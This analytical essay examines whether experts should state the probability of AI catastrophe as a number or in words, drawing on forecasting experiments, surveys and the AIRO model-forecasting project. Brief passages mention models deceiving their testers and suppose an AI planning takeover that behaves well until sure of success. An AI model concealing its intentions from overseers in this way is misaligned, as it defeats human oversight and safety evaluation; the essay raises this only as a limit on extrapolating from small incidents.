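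Cantrill calls the figure extraordinary and demands evidence to match. He also argues that intelligence alone can't build things in the physical world, and that robots seem unlikely to do so soon enough for the forecast to come true. He is disputing Hubinger's belief, not how Hubinger expressed it. His objection would apply almost as well to "AI will probably kill us all", which contains no number.

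Gold's advice has the same problem. If Hubinger had warned people in words, reporters would still have called him a senior Anthropic researcher, and readers would still have assumed he knew what he was talking about. 650 KENI's headline does this. Leaving out the number helps only if the number adds authority beyond what the job title gives, and none of the three shows that it does.

### Why a sincere guess can mislead

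Valentine explains how a number might add authority to a claim. He imagines a familiar online argument in which an AI company employee says there is a 20% chance that AI kills everyone, a critic accuses the employee of pretending to have a scientific model, and a defender replies that a probability is only a report of someone's state of mind. Valentine thinks this is what the employee means but not how the public understands the number.

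His argument runs as follows:

1. Most probabilities that ordinary people meet, such as rain forecasts, surgery odds and polls, come from well-understood procedures.
2. So when an expert states a probability in her own field, people assume that she used one too.
3. That assumption affects how far they change their own minds.
4. If she was guessing, they change their minds too much, even though she was sincere.

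Valentine's example is a financial adviser who tells you your portfolio has a 0.05% chance of going bust and later admits he ran no calculations. You would probably be angry, even if he truly believed the number. You might have spread your money more widely if you had known. Part of the trouble is that the number is so precise, since few people arrive at 0.05% by instinct.

The comparison with weather forecasts is apt because people have good reason to trust them. *Use and Communication of Probabilistic Forecasts*, a 2014 review, describes experiments in which calibrated probabilities improved people's weather-related decisions and increased their trust in the forecast. It also reports that people who see only forecasts without probabilities already have sensible expectations about how uncertain those forecasts are. Weather forecasters earned this trust by testing their numbers against the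 weather every day, but someone forecasting extinction can give a probability in the same format without having passed such a test.

Axios describes the same gap between speaker and audience. Inside an AI company, people may use a 10% p(doom) as shorthand for enormous uncertainty, while outsiders hear it as they would hear Boeing's head of safety announce a one in ten chance of disaster for the next generation of aircraft. This contrast is a little too simple, because Hubinger wrote that his company had no plan for the problem, so he surely wanted people to be alarmed. He and his listeners could agree that a 10% risk is intolerable and still disagree about how much evidence he had for that number.

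### Can the speaker just say it is a guess?

Valentine accepts that a speaker can avoid being misread by explaining where her number came from, but he thinks the explanation is usually lost when people quote her out of context. He suggests she say that there are no good models and that researchers disagree about background assumptions, then give the number she would choose if forced.

Hubinger's post is a weak test of that, because it had little for headlines to leave out. "I personally think" marks the number as his own opinion, but he doesn't explain how he reached it. Slashdot's *Anthropic Researcher Believes More Than 10% Chance AI 'Could Kill All Humans'* (2026) comes closest to marking it as opinion, with the verb "believes". Most other headlines used "says" or "warns". In its web page title, Fox Business wrote that a senior official "admits" the risk, as if he had been hiding an established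 fact.

Hinton's estimate is a better test, because he has warned that such figures are wild guesses. The Axios explainer printed his 10–20% with that warning. The Axios article about the wider panic, published the same day, left the warning out, though it was short and quotable and there was room for it. A caveat might be more likely to survive in the same clause as the number, as in "my guess is 10%", than in the sentence before, but an editor could still cut it. Kent's analysts had the same worry about their warning when they printed it in red across the tables themselves.

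Valentine's other suggestions have drawbacks too. A speaker can decline to give a number and say only that the risk is much too high, but Valentine admits that this conveys hardly anything. She can also quote a survey of AI researchers instead of giving her own view. The survey result is a real statistic, but it summarizes guesses, and "the median researcher said 5%" may sound even more like a measurement than "I think it's 5%".

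### Do precise numbers make officials reckless?

Intelligence agencies have long worried that numbers make estimates seem more rigorous than they are. Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017), in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, tested this worry on 407 national security officials, most of them American military officers, and about 3,000 members of the public recruited online. The researchers knew of no earlier direct test.

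In the first experiment, people read about a proposed operation and rated, on seven-point scales, how strongly they supported it and how strongly they favoured waiting for more information. The scenarios were a raid to free three aid workers held hostage in Syria, a drone strike, and a plan to help local forces fight insurgents. The researchers randomly assigned each person to read the probabilities either as phrases, such as "likely", or as percentages, such as 65%.

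If numbers create an illusion of rigour, people who see them should be more willing to act, or less interested in waiting. The researchers also considered whether numbers would make good odds look better and bad odds look worse. They found none of these effects, and on the whole, people who saw numbers supported the operations less.

| Group | Change in support when numbers replaced words | Statistically significant |
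|---|---|---|
| 208 officials, all three scenarios | −0.10 | No |
| 199 other officials, hostage scenario only | −0.81 | Yes |
| 1,458 members of the public, all three scenarios | −0.45 | Yes |

People who saw numbers were also more willing to wait. In the second group of officials, average support for delay rose from 3.14 to 4.11. The researchers conclude that the illusion-of-rigour argument failed, at least in the forms they tested.

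This is good evidence that percentages don't generally make people act hastily, but weaker evidence against Gold and Valentine. Both versions of the hostage scenario told readers that the analysts' judgements were subjective and based on incomplete information. The experiment therefore tested numbers with a warning in the same paragraph, the conditions most favourable to the reply to Valentine. It didn't test how readers respond to a bare "10%" in a headline.

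The two groups may also have been responding to different odds. In the hostage scenario, one group read that the hostages were "likely" to be at the site and that a rescue was then "very likely" to succeed. The other group read 65% and 80%, which multiply to a 52% chance of success. But most people take "likely" to mean about 75% and "very likely" about 85%, which multiply to about 64%. The risk of harming civilians was "unlikely" for one group and 35% for the other, though most people read "unlikely" as about 20%. The group given words saw the seven phrases listed in order, but without percentages. So they may have supported the raid more because the words made it seem safer and more likely to succeed. Friedman and colleagues don't report asking what probabilities readers took from the words, so their results can't rule this out. They do call for research into why numbers make people more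 cautious.

### Numbers can make the speaker overconfident

The second experiment tested the people who produce probabilities. The researchers randomly assigned participants to give either percentages or one of seven phrases, so the experiment also answers a question that rounding the Good Judgment Project's forecasts couldn't. Participants judged 35 statements, most of them about facts, such as whether Russia's economy had grown in 2014. Five were forecasts, such as whether Bashar al-Assad would be dead or out of Syria within six months.

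To score both groups fairly, the researchers converted the phrases into numbers and rounded the percentages to the same set of values. People who answered in percentages did worse than people who answered in phrases. The size of the gap depended on which numbers the researchers assigned to the phrases.

| Meaning given to each phrase | Officials: how much worse numbers scored | Public: how much worse numbers scored |
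|---|---|---|
| Average percentage for that phrase on that question | 14% | 11% |
| Midpoint of seven equal bands | 11% | 10% |
| Current US scale | 8% | 5% |
| How people usually read it | 6% | 4% |

The loss came from overconfidence. Officials who used numbers gave answers an average of 26 points away from 50%, compared with 19 points for those who used words. The researchers suggest that someone who feels fairly sure starts at 100% and comes down a little, to 95% or 90%. Given a list of phrases, she might instead choose "very likely", which covers probabilities as low as 80% on the current official American scale.

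Part of the gap may come from the scoring. People may use "remote" only for tiny probabilities, although the scale they had to use defined it as anything up to 14%. If so, those who used words were sometimes more confident than their scores reflected. That would explain why the gap shrinks by more than half when the researchers give the phrases their usual meanings.

Using numbers worsened the officials' Brier scores by about 0.03 and the public's by about 0.01, after the researchers allowed for differences in numeracy, education and so on. These losses are far larger than the 0.001 that an average forecaster in the tournament lost by rounding to the American scale, and closer to the 0.02 to 0.04 that writers lose when readers disagree about "likely" or "unlikely". The studies used different people and questions, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that an untrained person who switches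 from words to numbers may gain clarity and lose a similar amount of accuracy.

This drawback isn't inevitable. Among people who scored better than their group's median, words and numbers did about equally well. Training also seems to help. *The World is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025) studied 1,894 national security officials and found that two minutes of training significantly improved their performance. According to ScienceBlog's *Military Leaders Think They Know More Than They Do*, statements to which the officials gave a 90% chance of being true were true only about 60% of the time. A listener could therefore understand "90%" correctly and still be far too confident that the statement was true.

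### When "50%" means "no idea"

A number can also mean something other than the probability it names. In *Fifty-fifty = 50%?* (1999), the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff and Wändi Bruine de Bruin argued that many people who answer "50%" in surveys mean that they don't know. People ordinarily say "fifty-fifty" to mean this, and they carry the habit over when a survey asks for a number. This produces a surplus of answers at exactly 50%, and its size depends on how the question is asked.

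A few people who answer 50% because they have no idea can distort an average. Suppose eight of ten people put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 2% and the other two say 50% for this reason. The average is 11.6%, nearly six times the estimate the other eight gave, although the median stays at 2%. This might explain some of the gap between the mean and the median in surveys of AI researchers, but a respondent who believes the chance is 50% gives the same answer. An interviewer could distinguish the two by asking a follow-up question or letting people answer "don't know".

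Listeners may also treat an exact figure as a limit. In *Do Framing Effects Reveal Irrational Choice?* (2014), the psychologist David Mandel used a well-known puzzle about a disease that threatens 600 people. When told that "200 people will be saved" under one plan, most of his participants took this to mean at least 200. The study shows that people don't always read a plain figure as exact, but it was about numbers of people, so it doesn't show that they take "a 10% chance" to mean at least 10%.

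In Hubinger's case the change went the other way. He gave a lower bound, ">10%", and Maxwell's headline and Shendruk's "one in ten" turned it into an exact figure. Readers are only slightly misled if he privately thinks the risk is 12%, but if he thinks it is 40%, they now believe his estimate is a quarter of what it really is. Both figures are consistent with ">10%", though most listeners would expect someone who believed 40% to have said so.

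### One in twenty or one in fifteen million

The most striking evidence against taking numbers at face value comes from a Forecasting Research Institute survey of 912 college graduates, run alongside the tournament on threats to humanity that Hadshar describes. Asked for percentages, the graduates gave a median 5% chance that humanity would go extinct by 2100, and 2% for extinction caused by AI.

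The institute then asked people from the same sample in a different way. It showed them ten example probabilities, from a coin landing tails (1 in 2) through dying from lightning (1 in 300,000) to a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million), and then asked them to fill in the blank in "a 1-in-X chance".

| Event by 2100 | Median when asked for a percentage | Median when asked for "1 in X" | Ratio |
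|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | 5% | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |
| Extinction caused by AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |

For a population of eight billion, the percentage answer for human extinction implies 400 million expected deaths, while the other answer implies about 530 deaths. This gap is far larger than any disagreement over what "unlikely" or "serious" means.

The institute changed two things at once, so the result doesn't show which change mattered. People who think in percentages tend to use whole numbers, so someone who thinks extinction is possible but very unlikely may write 1% or 2%. The examples might have lowered the later answers instead, since someone who has just read about lightning may decide that extinction must be less likely. Another survey could separate these explanations by giving the same examples as percentages, or by asking for "1 in X" with only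 common events as examples.

Neither answer should be taken as what the public really believes. Most respondents had probably never put a number on extinction before, and they seem to have made one up to fit the scale they were given. They may have held a steady belief, roughly "it could happen but I don't expect it", that is compatible with a very wide range of numbers. If so, the precision of their answers came mostly from the wording of the question.

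Experts who have argued about AI risk for years should be less affected by a change of format, and superforecasters have more practice with small probabilities. But even a far smaller effect, such as a thousandfold reduction, would turn experts' median of 3% for AI extinction into about 1 in 33,000, which would justify very different policies.

AI researchers' estimates also depend on how a question is asked. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance* (2017) reports a survey that asked some researchers how likely AI was to reach a milestone by a given year, and others by what year it would reach a given probability. Someone with consistent beliefs should give matching answers to both. The two groups' answers differed on every forecasting question, and the paper averages the two versions. The questions were about dates, not extinction, but they concerned the respondents' own field.

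Format seems to affect people who read numerical estimates less than people who produce them. *Use and Communication of Probabilistic Forecasts* describes experiments with weather forecasts in which suiting the presentation to the reader's decision mattered much more than whether it gave a probability or a frequency. Studies also disagree about which format people understand better. None of those experiments included chances as small as one in a million.

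### Which error does more harm?

Words mainly produce disagreement about what probability the speaker has in mind. Numbers largely fix that, but they may lead readers to overestimate how much the speaker knows. A simple model shows how the two errors combine. Suppose a reader's new belief is a weighted average of the probability she thinks the speaker meant and the one she held before:

new belief = w × perceived probability + (1 − w) × old belief

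A reader's weight w, from 0 to 1, is how much she trusts the speaker's estimate over her own. Words make the perceived probability vary more, while a number may make w too high. In an invented example, the speaker means 20%, the reader starts at 1%, and the speaker's evidence deserves a weight of 0.2.

| What the reader hears | Perceived probability | Weight | New belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| A number, understood as a guess | 20% | 0.2 | 4.8% |
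| A number, mistaken for a calculation | 20% | 0.9 | 18.1% |
| A phrase, read too low | 5% | 0.2 | 1.8% |
| A phrase, read too high | 40% | 0.2 | 8.8% |
| A phrase, read too high and trusted too much | 40% | 0.9 | 36.1% |

With these figures, trusting a guess too much does more harm than misreading a phrase. Misreadings also partly cancel out in an audience's average, because some people read a phrase too high and others too low. If a number makes everyone trust the speaker too much, their estimates all shift in the same direction.

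The bottom row matters too, because readers can also overrate an expert who uses words instead of numbers. If they trust Hubinger because of his job, they may give "a serious chance" as much weight as "10%", and then they make both errors at once. A number can also lower trust. Someone persuaded by Shendruk would give the number almost no weight and stay at 1%, which is a mistake if the speaker does know something.

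No study appears to have measured both errors for the same message. Friedman and colleagues came close. They gave people the same scenario in words or numbers, but they measured support for an operation, not what readers thought the odds were or how good they thought the evidence was. Researchers can ask about the two separately. *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making* (Friedman and Zeckhauser, 2017), for example, reports survey experiments with 223 national security officials on the distinction between probability and confidence.

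To test this directly, researchers could ask people for their own estimate before and after they see an expert's, and for the probability they think the expert meant. The weight they gave the expert is then

w = (new belief − old belief) ÷ (perceived probability − old belief)

Someone who started at 1%, thought the expert meant 21% and ended at 6% moved 5 of the 20 points toward her estimate, which is a weight of 0.25. The researchers could randomly show people the estimate as a phrase, as a bare number or as a number the expert calls a guess. If people gave the bare number more weight than the phrase, Gold and Valentine would be right that numbers add authority. If the weights were equal, readers would be responding to the expert's title, and leaving out the number would only make her harder to understand.

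## How far does the argument carry for AI catastrophe?

Suppose Priya and Tom each tell a minister that there is a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050. Priya has spent a year on a model that splits the route to catastrophe into steps, as Carlsmith did. She based her estimate for each step on surveys, test results and the history of other technologies, and checked how much the final figure changed when she varied those estimates. Tom read two articles, and 10% felt about right to him. From their numbers, the minister knows how likely each of them thinks a catastrophe is, but not how well supported either estimate is.

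The evidence that people misread probability words doesn't help her with that. Wark, Kucharski and the others measured what numbers people attach to a phrase, and their results would be the same even if everyone who used the phrase had been guessing. The results are a good reason for Tom to say "10%" instead of "a serious risk", but they aren't evidence that his estimate is right.

*Disentangling some important forecasting concepts terms*, a forum post, distinguishes a person's best estimate from its resilience and its legibility, which people tend to confuse. Legibility is roughly how easily other people can follow the reasoning. Priya and Tom have the same best estimate but differ on the other two. But a detailed model doesn't guarantee a well-founded number. If Priya had guessed the probability of each step, the product would also have been a guess. And an engineer with thirty years' experience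 may have a hunch that she can't explain but that deserves more weight than Priya's model.

### Why the minister should care where the 10% came from

If the minister has to decide today, the difference between a hunch and a model may not matter, because both speakers gave her the same probability. It matters if she can wait. Say that a catastrophe would cost 100 units and a precaution that reliably prevents it costs 5, so the precaution is worthwhile above a 5% risk. A month of research would move Priya's estimate to either 8% or 12%, with equal chances. Tom's is much less resilient. There is a 5 in 7 chance that research would move it down to 2%, and a 2 in 7 chance that it would move it up to 30%. (These average out at 10%, as they must, since someone who expected to end up higher should have given a higher number already.)

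| | If she relies on Priya | If she relies on Tom |
|---|---|---|
| Probability today | 10% | 10% |
| Expected cost of taking the precaution now | 5 | 5 |
| Expected cost of researching first | 5 | 2.9 |
| Most she should pay for the research | 0 | 2.1 |

If the minister has Priya's estimate, research can't change the decision, because 8% and 12% are both above the threshold. If the minister has Tom's estimate, research will probably show that the precaution isn't needed. So "10%" alone is enough to decide whether to act, but not whether to act now or find out more first.

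### From 76 days to several decades

Friedman and colleagues found that rounding makes forecasts less accurate, using events they could score an average of 76 days after the forecast. They say they can't use their data to describe forecasts that extend several years ahead. The standard deviation was 80 days, so even a forecast two standard deviations longer than average had a horizon of only about eight months. Hubinger's estimate for the next decade has a horizon 48 times as long as the tournament's average, and an estimate for 2100 has one about 350 times as long.

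The result may still apply to longer forecasts. Friedman and colleagues worried that precision might help only on easy questions, so they set aside 109,240 "lay-ups", confident forecasts that people made in a question's last two weeks. They split the rest into three equal groups by time horizon and found generally consistent results across the groups. They also point out that international politics is unusually hard to forecast, with no accepted models or large, tidy data sets. If precision helps there, it may help in other hard subjects too.

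The physician Gregory Lewis gives a more general argument in *Use resilience, instead of imprecision, to communicate uncertainty* (2020). If a forecaster's estimates contain any information, rounding them should lose some of it, even if the loss is too small for a study to detect. This argument doesn't depend on the time horizon, but it assumes that long-range forecasts contain information, which is the point in dispute. It also doesn't account for the overconfident forecasters whose estimates improved when rounded.

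Forecasters' record on AI itself is discouraging. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against the last 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, who have the best record in geopolitics, underestimated it the most, along with the general public. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. These forecasts were about what AI would be able to do, not how much harm it would cause, so they don't directly test forecasts of catastrophe. Still, anyone who expects AI to advance slowly will tend to give a lower probability of catastrophe by any given date.

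The tournament on threats to humanity that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022 should eventually supply better evidence. According to the forum post *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the organisers designed the tournament to compare people's accuracy on questions for 2024, 2030 and 2050. It is too early to know whether those who did well on the 2024 questions will also do well on the later ones. If they do, short-term records will be some guide to whose forecasts of long-term risks to trust.

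Even if precision does help over decades, rounding would be a minor concern for forecasts of AI catastrophe. Rounding to seven equal bands adds about 0.0017 to the expected Brier score. If a forecaster's estimates are typically 3 percentage points away from what the best available evidence supports, her own error adds 0.0009, so rounding nearly triples the total. If they are typically 20 points away, her error adds 0.04, and rounding increases that by about 4%. Estimates of AI catastrophe are surely closer to the second case, so the tournament gives little reason to say 11% rather than 10%.

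The case for stating a number doesn't require that much precision, though. Readers of "a serious risk" can't tell whether it means 1% or 40%, and they will misread the phrase just as badly whether the event is a month or a century away. Someone who can only distinguish 1% from 10%, and 10% from 50%, still knows more than the phrase conveys.

### Should some dangers get only "possible"?

Kent reserved the word "possible" on its own for important things that analysts couldn't give odds for, and many people would put AI catastrophe in that category. Nikolas Prassas sums up this view in the title of his October 2026 essay, *AI Doom Is Radically Uncertain*. Axios told readers that there is no scientific way to work out the odds. Friedman and colleagues quote Keynes on matters where there is no basis for calculating a probability: "We simply do not know."

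One argument for this view is that probabilities can't represent complete ignorance. Someone with no evidence about AI has no more reason to expect that it will destroy the world than that it will transform it, or that it will do one or the other, so she should treat all three claims alike. But probabilities have to add up, so the third claim must be as probable as the first two combined. Unless she gives all three 0%, her numbers will favour the third claim without any evidence to justify it. On this view, "I don't know" is a complete and accurate answer, and any number would misrepresent her ignorance.

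The argument is sound for someone who knows nothing about AI, but people who have followed the field have evidence to use. Researchers can observe whether models deceive their testers, how quickly abilities improve, and how much companies spend on safety. This evidence is hard to weigh and people weigh it differently, so any estimate should have low resilience, meaning that new evidence could easily change it, but people can still make one.

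Kent also didn't think that a lack of evidence always ruled out giving odds. He imagines an officer who has found a new airfield in a foreign country and wants to say whether its owners will lengthen the runways. The owners may not have decided yet, so possibly no one knows. Kent says the officer can call it "possible", or can be bolder and say "probably" because lengthening them would be logical. An AI catastrophe also depends on decisions that companies and governments haven't made, but by Kent's standard that alone doesn't rule out giving odds.

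He wanted "possible" to prompt contingency planning, but officials can't tell from the word how much planning to do. An AI catastrophe, an asteroid strike and an alien attack are all possible, and a government with one budget for all three has to rank them.

### What a decision implies

Friedman and colleagues argue that the need to decide is a reason to give odds. They say it is "logically impossible" to support a high-stakes decision without believing that its chance of success is large enough to make it worthwhile. An official who backs a policy has therefore already roughly judged its chance of success, and the only question is whether she did so carefully. The publisher's summary of Friedman's *War and Chance* more cautiously describes assessing uncertainty as "sometimes logically necessary for making sound choices".

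An invented example shows how much a decision can reveal. Suppose that delaying the most powerful AI systems would delay new medicines, and that 2 million people would die as a result. The delay would remove some share of the risk that AI kills all 8 billion people. Since 2 million is 0.025% of 8 billion, the delay would be expected to save more lives than it loses if the risk is above 0.025% divided by that share.

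| Share of the risk that the delay removes | The delay is worthwhile if the risk is above |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.25% |
| 1% | 2.5% |
| 0.1% | 25% |

If a minister thinks the delay would remove a tenth of the risk but rejects it to save lives, she is acting as if the risk were below 0.25%. Even if she insists that nobody can put a number on AI catastrophe, she can't defend her decision by counting lives while also thinking 1% is a reasonable estimate.

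However, her decision gives less information than a forecast would. It implies an upper limit on her estimate but doesn't distinguish 0.2% from one in a billion. An observer who doesn't know how much she thinks the delay would reduce the risk can't infer even that limit, because she might believe that the risk is 10% and that the delay would barely reduce it. She might also not be weighing expected lives at all. Some people think a government may not let identifiable patients die to reduce a speculative danger, however many lives it expects to save, and some officials follow the law or avoid blame. "Logically impossible" is therefore too strong. The reply works against someone who weighs harms and benefits but claims to have no view of the odds, which probably describes most governments.

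It can also show that a precise p(doom) is unnecessary. The mathematician Timothy Gowers has joined the advisory panel of a new institute for mathematical work on AI safety. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026), he says he is far too uncertain to argue for any particular position on the risk. But he writes that if mathematicians could reduce it by 0.1%, they would save more than eight million lives in expectation. That figure is the same whether the risk falls from 50% to 49.9% or from 1% to 0.9%.

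Gowers must mean a reduction of 0.1 percentage points, since a thousandth of a 10% risk would be only about 800,000 lives. He also needs a reason to think mathematicians could achieve even that. He avoids one hard estimate by relying on another, and multiplying by eight billion people makes almost any effort look worthwhile unless the estimated reduction is extremely small.

### Harford's objection

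In *The problem with P(doom)* (2026), the economist and journalist Tim Harford starts from Tetlock's remedy for vague forecasts, which is to define an event that anyone can check, set a deadline and wait. Harford observes that waiting "is not wholly satisfactory as a tactic" when the prediction is that everyone will die.

Waiting would provide some evidence if humanity survived. Suppose one person puts the chance of extinction by 2036 at 50% and another puts it at 1%. If humanity is still here in 2036, the first gave that outcome a probability of 50% and the second 99%, so someone who had thought them equally credible should now favour the second by about two to one. That is weak evidence after a ten-year wait, and it can only favour the lower forecast, because nobody would be left to update after an extinction. Survival would hardly help anyone choose between forecasts of 1% and 0.1%.

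Harford also doubts that trading estimates is a good way to begin a serious conversation. He retells a story from Kees van der Heijden's book *Scenarios* (1996) about planners at a mainframe computer company. They had carefully forecast world demand for computing power, in millions of instructions per second, but hadn't thought about what machines would supply it. They could have forecast demand exactly and still not have foreseen laptops and games consoles.

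A p(doom) has the same limitation, since two officials who agree on 10% may be thinking of dangers that need different safeguards. But the planners' mistake was to ask only one question, and they could have made it just as easily with a forecast in words, such as "strong demand". Harford's story is a reason to ask how a catastrophe would happen as well as how likely it is.

Some evidence supports his doubt about conversations. In the 2022 tournament, participants compared estimates and could earn money by persuading others, yet few changed their minds, even among the most active. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes a more productive use of the numbers. The worried group and the sceptics, whose estimates were 20% and 0.12%, looked together for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their views most. They still ended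 the project far apart, but they had moved from comparing overall estimates to asking what each side expected to see.

McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) turned this into a method in *Conditional Trees*. Their interviews with 21 AI experts and three superforecasters produced 75 questions whose answers should be informative about the long-term risk. Ranking such questions would have been hard without numbers, because a good question is one whose answer would change someone's estimate a lot. This suggests that exchanging p(doom)s can start a useful conversation if people go on to ask what would change their estimates.

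Even numerical forecasts that nobody will ever score can be useful, because a series of them shows when opinion shifts. In 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger compares them to surveys of professional economic forecasters, who have given their expectations for inflation and growth since the 1960s. Phrases would be much worse for tracking opinion, as Anthropic's repeated "very low" showed.

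### Forecasting the smaller disasters too

Harford sees more promise in the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), a project involving Tetlock. (Harford calls it the "Automatic AI Risks Outlook".) The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduced it on 11 September. AIRO asks AI models to forecast a range of disasters, many of them small enough that people would survive to check the forecasts.

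*Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* uses the four models that score highest on an index of general capability, with at most one from each model family. At launch these were OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5 Pro and Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and Opus 5. According to the project page, the models run every week. Each one chooses its own web searches, reads what it finds and submits probabilities with a short rationale and its main sources. The headline figure is the median of the four answers.

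AIRO defines a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 10% of the world's population. The table shows the models' forecasts from 10 September 2026 beside those of the institute's panel of human experts, who answered similar questions in May and June. A dash means the launch post gives no figure.

| Deadline | Caused by AI: models | Caused by AI: experts | Any cause: models | Any cause: experts |
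|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within 12 months | 0.01% | — | 0.04% | — |
| End of 2030 | 0.47% | 0.3% | 1.1% | — |
| End of 2050 | 6% | 2% | 8.5% | 4.2% |
| End of 2100 | 12.3% | 5% | 19% | 10% |

The four models' figures for an AI catastrophe by 2050 ranged from 1.5% (Opus 5) to 7.5% (GPT-6 Astra), a fivefold difference that the median doesn't show. Harford's column gives the AI figure as less than 5%, although his 8.5% for a catastrophe of any cause matches the launch post. A later weekly run may have lowered the AI figure, which would be a large change in a few weeks for a 24-year forecast.

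AIRO also estimates how the risk depends on the speed of AI progress. The models forecast the top score on the capability index six months ahead, then estimate the risk again assuming faster progress. When each model assumed a score at the 75th percentile of its own forecast, the estimated chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42, which would raise an estimate of 0.47% to roughly 0.7%.

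The institute trusts the models because the best of them have caught up with superforecasters on ForecastBench, its benchmark of forecasting questions. But a benchmark can only score questions that already have answers, so it can't show whether AIRO's long-range forecasts are accurate. The human tournament has the same problem. The models also may not add much independent evidence, because they learned from overlapping text and search the same web, where they can read Hinton's estimate and the expert panel's.

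Only AIRO's forecasts of smaller disasters can be checked against what happens. AIRO forecasts the total harm from cyber attacks, human-caused epidemics and misaligned AI systems at several levels of severity. Deaths, illness or economic damage can each meet a threshold, so one threshold is 100,000 deaths *or* $220 billion in damage. A headline that mentioned only the deaths would therefore mislead readers, because the forecast probability may come mostly from expensive incidents that kill few people.

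Even if AI accidents that kill at least 1,000 people became common enough to count, a forecaster estimating the frequency of accidents that kill at least 800 million would have to assume how quickly accidents become rarer as they get worse. The data could barely test that assumption, and a small change in it would change the estimate more than fivefold. If each tenfold increase in deaths makes accidents a third as frequent, those that kill at least 800 million are about 650 times rarer than those that kill at least 1,000, but they are about 3,600 times rarer if each increase makes accidents a quarter as frequent.

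Extrapolation fails altogether if the worst catastrophe has no smaller versions. An AI system planning to take control might behave well until it was sure of success, so a record without accidents would be no reason to think it safe. AIRO's smaller forecasts should therefore be more informative about misuse and accidents than about a takeover. They will at least show whether the models overestimate AI's harms in general, which nobody can learn from a p(doom).

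### Ranges, sets of probabilities and resilience

People who dislike both "possible" and a bare "10%" often give a range. "Between 1% and 20%" rules out most of the probabilities that "a serious risk" could mean, and it doesn't sound like a measurement. But a range is ambiguous. The speaker may be reporting how much experts disagree, how much her own estimate might change, or a set of probabilities she refuses to choose between.

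The forecasting group Samotsvety (2024) avoids this by publishing individual forecasts alongside their range and a combined figure. For catastrophes from unintentional biological or chemical causes, the individual probabilities are 10%, 2% and 0.8%, and the combined figure is 2.6%. Readers can see that one forecaster's estimate is five times the next highest. Some entries also give reasons, including one that says only "Vibes", which is a poor basis for a forecast but is honestly reported.

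Some philosophers and statisticians think that someone with poor evidence should have a set of probabilities, containing every value the evidence allows, rather than a single one. On this view, she should take an action if it is worthwhile at every probability in the set and reject it if it is worthwhile at none. Suppose her set for human extinction from AI runs from 0.1% to 10%. She should support a policy that is worthwhile at any risk above 0.05% and oppose one that is worthwhile only above 20%.

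The set doesn't settle whether to accept a delay that removes a tenth of the risk, because some of its probabilities are above the 0.25% threshold for that delay and some are below. She then needs another rule, such as planning for the highest probability in the set, which amounts to acting as if the risk were 10%. She also has to justify the ends of the set. If the evidence is too poor to support 2%, it is hard to see how it supports exactly 0.1% as the lowest reasonable figure.

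Lewis would keep the single number and state its resilience separately. In his example, someone whose best guess is 0.37 but who is very unsure of it should say "0.37" and add that she would expect another hour's thought to move it up or down by a factor of two. She should not blur the guess into "roughly 0.4" or "fairly unlikely". He also suggests predicting what better forecasters would say, for example by giving 12% and a 95% chance that the superforecasters' median would be between 0% and 45%.

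His wording could be slightly misleading. A change by a factor of two would take 0.37 to either 0.74 or 0.185, and these average 0.37 only if the lower figure is twice as likely as the higher one. Someone who thinks both are equally likely should raise her estimate now, to about 0.46.

The proposal partly answers Harford, because resilience can be checked before any catastrophe happens. If Tom says that a month of research would probably change his estimate by a factor of three, he can do the research and check. If his estimates keep moving much further than he predicts, he is overconfident about how much he knows. This check doesn't show whether his probability is right, and a stubborn person's estimate will look resilient whatever the evidence.

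Lewis admits that the extra words aren't always worth it, and says nobody needs error bars on when a friend will be back from town. In public, listeners may also take an exact figure like 12% as a sign of expertise and ignore the rest of the sentence. A change from 10% to 12% would rarely matter for AI catastrophe, so a speaker can round the number and still follow the more useful half of Lewis's advice, which is to say how far the estimate might move.

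When Kent's office faced questions it couldn't answer, it called its papers "intelligence assumptions for planning" rather than "estimates", said where the evidence ended, and gave ranges instead of single figures. At other times it listed the conditions on which a forecast depended and hoped that readers would watch for them. It still makes sense to put these kinds of qualifications beside a number.

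### Rewriting a vague sentence

Consider the sentence "Advanced AI poses a serious risk of catastrophe." A researcher who believed it might have meant something like this:

> If governments do not slow the development of AI, my best guess is a 5% chance that, by the end of 2050, AI will directly cause the deaths of more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. Another month of research could easily move me to 2% or 15%. I have no statistical model and am relying on published arguments and other people's forecasts.

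The figures are invented, but each part prevents a particular misreading.

| Part | Wording | What a reader of the vague sentence might think |
|---|---|---|
| Event | AI directly causes the deaths of more than a tenth of humanity within five years | She means extinction, or an accident that kills fifty people |
| Deadline | By the end of 2050 | She means this decade, or some time in the next thousand years |
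| Condition | If governments do not slow the development of AI | She has already allowed for new laws |
| Number | 5% | She means 1%, or 40% |
| Range | Could easily move to 2% or 15% | She has settled on her view |
| Basis | Best guess, no statistical model | She has calculated it |

The event needs the most careful definition, because even specialists use "catastrophe" for very different things. *Prioritizing risks from AI* reports that experts put the chance of "catastrophic outcomes" within five years above 10% for 18 of the 24 types of AI risk they considered. AIRO's estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe by the end of 2030 is under half a percent. Most of the difference probably comes from the definitions. The expert study's threshold was a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, while AIRO's is about 800 million deaths.

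If a speaker gives a probability without specifying the event and the deadline, someone else may supply them. The institute's post introducing AIRO attributes to Dario Amodei an estimate of a 25% chance of human extinction within the next few decades, but his estimate had no deadline and wasn't specifically about extinction.

Although the condition prevents one misreading, a reader may drop it and repeat the 5% as the overall risk. Suppose the researcher thinks there is a 70% chance that governments won't slow AI down, and that the risk would be 1% if they did. Her overall figure is then 0.7 × 5% + 0.3 × 1%, or 3.8%. If she expects people to quote only one number, she should give the 3.8%.

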